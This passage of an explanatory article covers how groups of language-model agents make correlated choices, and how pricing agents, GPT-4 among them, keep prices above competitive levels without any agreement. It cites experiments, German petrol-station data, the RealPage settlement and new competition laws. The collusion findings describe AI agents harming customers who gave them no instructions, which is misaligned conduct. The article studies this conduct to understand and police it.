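Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent an identifier, a long random string like those software attaches to records. When each agent had a different identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses of 0.041 to 0.051, close to the loss for independent choices. When all four agents in a group saw the same identifier, the loss rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, close to the loss for perfectly correlated choices. All four agents made the same choice in 91% of these groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini. The loss would have been lower, at 0.111, if no agent had ever participated.

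The models used the identifier as a source of randomness without being told to. Each agent's choice looked irregular from one identifier to the next, but agents with the same identifier usually reached the same answer. Identical prompts alone did not produce this agreement in GPT-6 Sol. Without an identifier, 39% of its groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected if agents chose independently.

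Giving each agent a different identifier did not always prevent crowding. When the four identifiers were generated in the same millisecond and so shared a timestamp, over 90% of agents participated, and the losses rose to 0.385 and 0.368. Sharing an identifier added 0.17 to the loss for both GPT-6 Sol and Gemini. Explicitly instructing the agents to choose at random and independently reduced this increase to 0.12 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 for Gemini.

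The models did much better when the prompt supplied the randomness. When each agent received a private random number, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini participated exactly when the number was below one third, in all 768 answers. In a related auditing task, the four tested models chose cases for human review either predictably or too rarely on their own, but followed random draws closely when given them. These results make external randomness a promising safeguard.

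### When the shared information is correct

The road warning was a forecast that turned out to be wrong, but a November experiment from the same group suggests that accurate information would not avoid the problem either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent computing jobs to two servers. Server A had recovered from a failure, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. In the last round, nine jobs remained. Server A could process six and server B two.

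The agents then saw a record of a successful request to A, which showed that it was working again. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A. They completed about six of a possible eight jobs and left B idle. An agent competing with eight others for A had a 6/9 chance of success but would have been certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, favouring B, the smaller server, and completing 4.88 jobs on average.

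Agents that choose independently can't reliably complete eight jobs, because the number that go to each server varies. If they all choose A with the same probability, the best probability is about 74%, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. The agents did not initially know that nine jobs remained, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time when told.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall. GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same number of requests to A in both versions (160 of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones), but it completed 5.12 jobs per group with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones. Gemini completed 5.50 with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones. Haiku kept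 choosing A whatever the number.

This comparison separates the effect of agents responding alike from the effect of bad judgement better than the road experiment does. GPT-6.1 Sol chose each server about as often in both versions, so the difference in completed jobs must come from which agents chose the same server together.

Crowding did no harm when there was room for everyone. Sending every request to A wasted nothing if only six jobs remained, or if the agents had a second round to finish. An operator therefore needs to know how similar the agents are and how much spare capacity there is.

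### Trying to be different

Ballestero and colleagues call the baseline similarity of AI systems' choices primary algorithmic monoculture. Strategic algorithmic monoculture is the part of that similarity that changes when agents have a reason to match or differ. In their experiment, the models were better than people at matching but much worse at differing.

Copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time when they were rewarded only for naming different things, such as two different cities. People did so only 4% of the time. The reward did have an effect, since the copies had matched 58% of the time with no incentive either way. Pairing two different models lowered the rate to 9%, which was still higher than the rate among people.

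Differing should be easier than matching, since two agents that each name a random letter of the alphabet differ 96% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models often made a sensible plan to pick something obscure. But copies of a model that find the same answer obvious may also agree on which answer is obscure, and so pick the same one.

Telling a model to write out a long list and pick from it at random reduced the clashes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped, but it made models worse at choosing the same option when they were supposed to. Reasoning models were better than others at choosing different options, and DeepSeek-R1 clashed with itself 11% of the time. Pairs that agreed most when they had no incentive also tended to clash most when they were supposed to differ. This similarity could also lead a reviewing model to repeat the mistakes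 of the model it checks.

### Whether stronger or more varied models do better

Mori and Johnson tested language models in a version of the bar problem, where agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource such as electricity. With four agents and enough for two, agents that each decided by an independent coin flip would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds on average. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%.

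Mori and Johnson link the overloads to similar reasoning, but the agents may just have requested too often. In this game, an agent that holds back wins a point only if all three others make a request, so requesting is usually the better choice. At the symmetric Nash equilibrium of a single round, each agent independently requests a unit about 65% of the time, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models behaved roughly as self-interested players would if their choices were uncorrelated.

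The larger models did worse than that, but Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also varied in the personalities assigned to the agents and in the method for adding randomness. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three with only one unit available, "optimists" overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and "risk-averse" agents in 25%. The models tested, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones.

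Variety among agents does not always reduce crowding. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents built around very small language models and sharing a limited resource. When the resource could serve more than about half of them, mixing models and letting the agents learn reduced overloads almost to zero. When it could serve fewer, the same changes made overloads more common than in the simplest group.

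In Johnson's experiment, the agents in the simplest group made independent random choices, at a rate already set to match the capacity. The experiment shows that such agents can beat a mixed group of learners when a resource is scarce. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should all run identical, cheap software. But the experiment doesn't show that identical language models would also beat a mixed group, and seven cars that all reasoned from the same information could still arrive together.

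### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs much simpler than AI agents have already amplified one another's behaviour in a real market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reports that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier.

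The regulators' staff traced the crash to a mutual fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

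This was dangerous because the selling program sold more when trading volume rose, and trades between the high-frequency firms raised the volume even though hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep. The report concludes that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

The crash shows that automated agents can push each other to extremes without exchanging messages, because each one reacts to prices and volumes that the others have changed. It is weaker evidence that identical agents are dangerous, because the selling program and the high-frequency programs followed different rules, and the sequence began with one very large order in a market that was already falling. Nobody can rerun that afternoon with a more varied set of programs to see whether prices would have held, whereas the road and server experiments allow that kind of comparison.

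## How pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

When the pricing agents of rival sellers settle on a high price, the sellers earn more at their customers' expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

High prices sustained this way are a safety failure even though no agent malfunctions. Each agent earns as much profit as it can, as its owner asked, so the owner has no reason to complain. The customers who pay the higher prices gave the agents no instructions and may not know that software set the price. As with the commuters, testing one agent by itself wouldn't reveal the problem.

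### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and customers buy from whoever is cheaper. If both charge the same high price, they split a daily profit of 10. Either could take nearly all of it by charging a cent less, but then the other would do the same, and so on until the price reached cost. If the sellers set prices only once, selling at cost is the only Nash equilibrium. Any price above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price is called supracompetitive.

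Sellers who compete every day have a reason not to undercut each other. Suppose two sellers each follow a trigger strategy, charging the high price as long as the other does and the competitive price forever after any cut. A seller who undercuts then earns more today but less on every later day. The sellers don't need to exchange messages, because each can see what the other charges.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit of profit in the next period is worth today. Let $\pi_c$ be a seller's profit per period when both keep the price high, $\pi_d$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi_n$ its profit at the competitive price. Keeping the price high forever is worth $\pi_c/(1-\delta)$, so it is at least as good as undercutting if

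$$\frac{\pi_c}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_d + \frac{\delta\,\pi_n}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_d - \pi_c}{\pi_d - \pi_n}.$$

In the example, each seller earns 5 by keeping the price high, 10 by undercutting and 0 once the punishment starts. The threshold is therefore (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = 1/2. With $n$ sellers, each earns 10/$n$ from the high price, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/$n$, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 4/5 for five.

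Software that often changes prices can easily exceed these thresholds. A seller that reprices daily and could earn 5% a year on its money has a discount factor of about 0.9999.

The threat also requires that the other seller notice the cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the threshold when the rival detects a cut only with probability $\rho$:

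$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_d - \pi_c}{\pi_d - \pi_c + \rho\,(\pi_c - \pi_n)}.$$

For the two sellers above, the threshold is 1/(1 + $\rho$), which is 1/2 if the rival always notices a price cut, 2/3 if it notices half the time, and 10/11 if it notices one cut in ten. Information about competitors' prices, which helps customers find a bargain, also helps sellers enforce a high price.

As in the number game, the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the sellers will reach. In this example, undercutting doubles a seller's profit at any shared price, so the threshold is 1/2 at every price. Sellers who are patient enough could sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of both businesses would charge.

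### From trial-and-error learners to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published an experiment showing that simple programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each price the program could charge in each situation. Here, a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates that price's score using the profit it earned and the scores available in the new situation.

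Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes two pricing programs that learned to retaliate against each other's price cuts, though nobody had programmed them to. The threat of a price war kept prices high, and after a price war, the programs slowly returned to the high price.

Some economists doubted that such programs would matter in practice, because they need long training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two agents running on GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. The agents sold slightly different products, so a cheaper seller gained customers without taking all of them.

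Each agent received up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also kept notes from one period to the next. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first repeated the goal of long-run profit and included a warning against undermining profitability. The second included the statement that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also knew that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt added no new information.

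The agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. (The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the erasure can't explain the difference.)

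Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, when demand for the two products was unequal, and in auctions. They also describe a cautious merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers. GPT-4 said it would not. Several merchants could each get this answer, deploy the model in good faith, and still end up charging their customers more.

### High prices by mistake

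Programs can also keep prices high because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program try prices in the same order. They charge the same price every day, so their records might show a profit of 5 at the high price and 2 at a low one. Neither record includes the 10 a copy could earn by charging slightly less than the other. Both copies therefore keep the price high, without either threatening the other.

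*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study of this effect by Hansen, Misra and Pai. Other researchers found high prices among programs that explored too little, including some without enough memory to carry out a threat. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that even programs that experiment at random can end up coordinating their prices if each updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged.

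A better learning method can remove these errors. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depended on whether a program also calculated what it would have earned at other prices. A program that did so would find the missing 10 in its records.

Economists have traditionally used this distinction to define collusion. On their view, sellers collude when rewards and punishments give each one a reason to keep its price high. If prices are high without such a scheme, some seller must be failing to maximize its profit.

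### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues challenge that view with a proof about a common kind of learning algorithm. An algorithm has no regret if, after many rounds, no single fixed price would have earned it noticeably more per round against the prices its rival charged. The stronger "no-swap-regret" property also means it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging $3 each time it had charged $4. When both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices end up competitive.

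Problems can arise when only one seller uses such an algorithm. Suppose a customer will pay up to $1 for a product that costs nothing to make, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers.

1. Seller B ignores seller A and picks its price at random each day. It charges the full $1 on 37% of days. Otherwise it charges between 37 cents and $1, with odds such that its price is at least $x$ dollars with probability $0.37/x$.
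2. If seller A charges just under $x$, it makes a sale with probability $0.37/x$, so it earns about $x \times 0.37/x$ = 37 cents a day on average. This is the same for every price in the range.
3. B shifts its odds very slightly towards higher prices, which makes a price just under $1 the best choice for A. A's algorithm learns to charge that price.
4. B now sells on the 63% of days when it picks a lower price. These sales also earn it about 37 cents a day on average.

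The customer pays about 74 cents on average, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero. B can't threaten A, because B's prices don't depend on anything A does. If B tried to earn more by always charging slightly less than A, A would learn to lower its price. A has no reason to change either, because it already chooses the best reply to B's prices.

The proof covers any no-regret learner facing a rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The proof guarantees only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but numerical tests by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues indicate that the actual fraction is at least 2/*e*, or about 74%, as in the example.

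Jason Hartline, a computer scientist who has studied no-swap-regret pricing, told Quanta Magazine that this isn't algorithmic collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and a single player must be able to avoid it. His objection to the word "collusion" is reasonable, but seller A's customers still pay 74 cents even though seller A already uses the kind of algorithm he recommends.

### What the agents see

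Language model agents don't come with a fixed learning rule like the ones in these proofs. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the prices these agents set depend heavily on how a developer connects the agents to the market.

The researchers began with a market in which the cheapest seller gets every sale, and tested seven standard learning algorithms against each other for ten million periods. Prices ended close to the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, and in five of the seven pairings with it. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits were slow to get there, however, taking between 100,000 and 10 million periods.

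Language model agents could keep prices high in the same market. In one set-up, each agent saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period. Consumers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. In another set-up, each agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, the agent gave probabilities for a range of prices, and software drew the actual prices from them. Consumers then kept 95% of the gains.

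Bichler and colleagues varied these features separately in a market with slightly different products. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the increase above the competitive price, as did summarizing the history, and doing both lowered it further. With the complete second set-up, prices were above the competitive level by only 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

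The information the agents received also changed how often they wrote about their rival. They discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had full histories and could see rival prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. This fits the theory that sellers need to observe each other to sustain a high price.

But hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run, an agent with full information faced an agent that could see only its own sales and profits. The first agent repeatedly charged a high price, and the second learned from its sales that it could charge nearly as much. The second agent earned 71% of the profit in the final 100 periods. When it could see its rival's prices, the average price was even higher, close to the maximum allowed. (These were single runs, so the difference between them may be partly luck.)

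Sellers can have a reason to adopt language models even if no other seller uses one. Against four standard learning algorithms, agents in the second set-up earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. Customers may benefit from the undercutting at first, but the same incentive could lead every seller to adopt such agents.

### Sellers who differ

Most early experiments paired identical agents, but real sellers differ in their software, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues tested whether such differences would stop agents from keeping prices high. They used a small open-weight DeepSeek model and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

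"Patient" agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, while "short-sighted" agents had one of zero. The competitive price for two sellers was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.92.

| Sellers | Price above $1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 141 |
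| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 2% | Never |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 3% | Never |

Differences in patience and data reduced the price increase by more than half, but a difference in model size hardly affected it. The larger model tended to hold a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

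Keppo and colleagues understated the price increases for three or more sellers because they measured every increase against $1.47, the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Their demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Against these prices, the increases were about 46%, 23% and 15%. Prices were still lower with five sellers than with three, as the theory predicts, but five sellers priced much further above the competitive level than the reported 3% suggests.

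In the pair with unequal patience, one seller cared only about today's profit. Under trigger strategies, that should be enough to bring back the competitive price, yet prices stayed 10% above it. Part of the explanation may be that the products differ, so a seller can raise its rival's price a little just by keeping its own high. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65. By the demand formula, a short-sighted rival then earns the most by charging about $1.55, well above the competitive price of $1.47.

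Keppo and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, but the price increases were much larger. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% for agents with unequal patience and 42% for agents with unequal data. Even mismatched GPT-5-mini agents raised prices more than well-matched DeepSeek agents did, so the choice of model can matter more than differences in patience or data.

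### Markets that mix companies' models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four sellers and models from four companies. He used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, and ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

A profit index of 0 in the table means the competitive profit, and 1 means the monopoly profit. A consumer index of 1 means consumers did as well as under competition, and 0 means they did as badly as under a monopoly.

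| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Consumer index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 of 20 |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 of 20 |
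| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's profit index was low because prices in most of the all-GPT runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. An investigator looking only at profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones.

Mixing models did not lower profits reliably. The average profit index was 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one of each model came close to competition, but two Gemini agents raised prices when paired with two DeepSeek agents. (The effects for individual two-model mixtures were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.)

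Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average opening prices. They usually stopped lowering their prices after about 30 periods, and the price tended to stay where it was by then. When Gemini was paired with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. DeepSeek made more money, even though Gemini did more to raise the price, so the seller with the largest profit is not necessarily the one whose agent pushed prices up.

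### Divided markets and trading profits

Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of each of two products to supply, and divided the market without communicating. According to Lee, each firm tended to leave its rival the product that the rival could make more cheaply. The cost differences made this form of anti-coordination easier by giving the agents an obvious way to divide the products. Such specialization can lower production costs, but it leaves buyers of each product with fewer sellers to choose from.

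In financial markets, traders with good information normally compete to use it, which moves the price and reduces their profits. Fish and colleagues note that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that speculators using Q-learning programs could sustain profits above the competitive level. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes later research by Dou and Goldstein indicating that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. If trading programs did this in a real market, other investors would lose money, much as customers do when sellers keep prices high.

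### Strategy or poor learning?

Researchers disagree about whether pricing agents coordinate or just price badly. Some evidence fits strategic coordination well. In Keppo and colleagues' study, patient agents charged high prices while short-sighted ones competed, as the theory of threats predicts. In Fish and colleagues' study, agents charged more when their notes included warnings of a price war.

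The punishments were mild, though. Under the prompt that produced the highest prices, Fish and colleagues' agents lowered their price by about 10 cents on average in the period after a rival cut its price by a dollar. A trigger strategy would have returned them to the competitive price at once. After period 30 in Lee's experiment, Gemini agents cut their prices only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude agents 18%. Rivals could often undercut them without starting a price war, so the threat of one can't fully explain why prices stayed high.

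Other results look like mistakes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every agent stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT-5-mini's 57% price increase in Keppo and colleagues' experiment also went well past the monopoly level, to about $2.31. By the demand formula, each seller earned about 0.24 per period at that price, only slightly more than the 0.22 under competition and well below the 0.34 at the monopoly price.

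The evidence therefore supports a mixed explanation. Language models respond to rivals and to the prospect of a price war, but they also settle on convenient prices and stop checking whether another would earn more. Customers are worse off either way, but knowing the cause helps predict what will happen as models improve. Agents that overlook a profitable price cut may learn to make it, which would help customers, while agents that already avoid price cuts because they expect retaliation may become better at keeping prices high. Seller A, in the example with no threats, made no mistake that a better model would correct.

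The variety of sellers in real markets may keep prices competitive, depending on how the sellers differ. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices close to competitive, but pairing a large model with a small one did not. Lee also cites a study of two-seller markets in which models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of the same model. A market with several suppliers of pricing software could still have high prices if one widely used model starts with high prices and the others follow it.

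A direct way to test whether an agent's high price is strategy or error would be to make the agent cut its price partway through a run, let its rivals respond, and count its profits over the following periods. If the agent earns more than it would have without the cut, its high price was a mistake; otherwise, it had a good reason to keep the price high. Bichler and colleagues identify this kind of test as a next step and don't claim that the high prices they observed were equilibria.

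## Finding and policing tacit collusion in real markets

Researchers can look for tacit collusion in a simulated market by calculating the competitive price and comparing it with what the agents charge. This is harder in real markets, where nobody knows the competitive price for certain and sellers rarely disclose what software they use. Some of the best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public.

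### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title. Since they had no record of which stations used the software, they looked for sudden changes in four features of each station's pricing:

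- how many times a day it changed its prices
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how its prices responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how its prices responded to local weather.

For each feature, they found the week with the sharpest change. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market, whereas coincidental changes would have been more evenly spread.

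Stations that bought the software may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as expecting higher profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices might help their stations pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, or 1.5 cents a litre for a station that earns 10 cents a litre above its costs.

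Two comparisons suggest that the software weakened competition. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, whereas software that simply predicted demand better should also have helped stations that had none. And in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In those markets they were almost 40% higher than where no station had adopted. (An earlier version of the study by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28% for markets with two stations.)

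Where every station had adopted, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the theory that sellers avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so another change in how a station competed could look like new software. Using the brand's adoption rate doesn't fully solve this, because a head office might have introduced the software and a new pricing policy together. But a new policy would probably also have affected stations without competitors, whose margins didn't rise.

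The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. If they did, its supplier may have passed information between them, in which case any collusion would not be purely tacit. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software. They say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies acted anticompetitively.

Software may raise prices less when people can overrule it. In the experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use a pricing algorithm, but the experiment found only limited evidence that it promoted collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut the prices it set. German stations may have interfered less, since Clark and Ershov note that developers of such software say most customers let it run without intervening.

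### RealPage and the landlords' data

The best-known legal case about pricing software, against RealPage, involves more than tacit collusion. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used it to recommend rents to each of them. The software therefore gave the landlords a channel for sharing information, even if they never spoke to each other.

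The department also alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, according to ProPublica. RealPage's lawyer said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

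A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are:

- **Recommending rents:** RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data, with narrow exceptions. For example, a building with too little history of its own may borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
- **Training models:** Nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases.
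- **Geography:** Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. RealPage may not use nonpublic data to train new models that distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
- **Price limits:** Recommended rents must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage.
- **Contact between landlords:** RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data or host discussions of pricing strategy.
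- **Oversight:** A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by 18 months.

The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* notes that the settlement does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. In October 2026, another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a case brought by renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

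Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the government's settlement a sham and told Common Dreams, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." The settlement limits the sharing of landlords' private data through RealPage but leaves the company free to use public data. It would not stop separate pricing agents from learning to keep rents high by watching each other's advertised prices.

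### What the law requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to show one without "plus factors", which are signs that they coordinated instead of deciding independently.

European Union law also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. According to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, EU authorities apply this rule to competitors that exchange sensitive information indirectly through a platform or algorithm. The rule could therefore cover a service that pools data as RealPage's did. It is much harder to apply to two sellers whose agents only watch public prices, and Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

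The UK's Competition and Markets Authority set out its position in March 2026. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four situations:

1. Sellers agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement, which is clearly illegal. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to put this into effect.
2. Sellers exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data service, which can also be illegal.
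3. Sellers use software that reacts predictably to the market, for example by following a price leader and punishing price cuts.
4. AI systems told to maximize profit learn to coordinate, although nobody intended them to.

In the third situation, the UK's ban on cartels applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA may be able to use a market investigation, which lets it address coordination without showing that the firms reached an understanding. The statement treats autonomous coordination by AI agents as a possibility and cites only simulations as evidence. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, a CMA investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott announced the same month concerns suspected data sharing through a tool run by CoStar.

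Several US states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes this as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommendations, but it doesn't define coercion.

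A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that AB 325 applies to public as well as private data. The law also makes explicit that plaintiffs don't have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action, although most California courts already took this view. Two sellers running the same language model might fit the definition of a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

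New York went further for housing. Its law treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing this provision. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), the judge held that the software's recommendations are commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, but called the decision a "close call".

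The judge objected that the provision did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data (Lowenstein Sandler, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*, 2026). A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the blocked provision. The attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider. RealPage opposes the request (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

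If other courts follow this reasoning, states will find it easier to restrict the pooling of confidential data than to restrict software that uses public prices, which are enough for tacit collusion.

### Should high prices be enough?

Customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it. Authorities have traditionally looked for communication between sellers, partly because they can't observe the pricing rules in people's heads, but they can inspect a pricing program. Clark and Ershov describe proposals to ban particular pricing rules and to test programs in simulated markets before sellers use them. A program that punished rivals' price cuts to keep prices high would fail the test.

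Such a test would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition. The German stations that quickly matched price cuts may have been discouraging future cuts, but customers also want sellers to match a lower price, so a ban on quick matching could protect high prices. Language model agents are even harder to test. Their pricing depends on the prompt and the market data as well as the model, so an authority that tested only the model could miss collusion.

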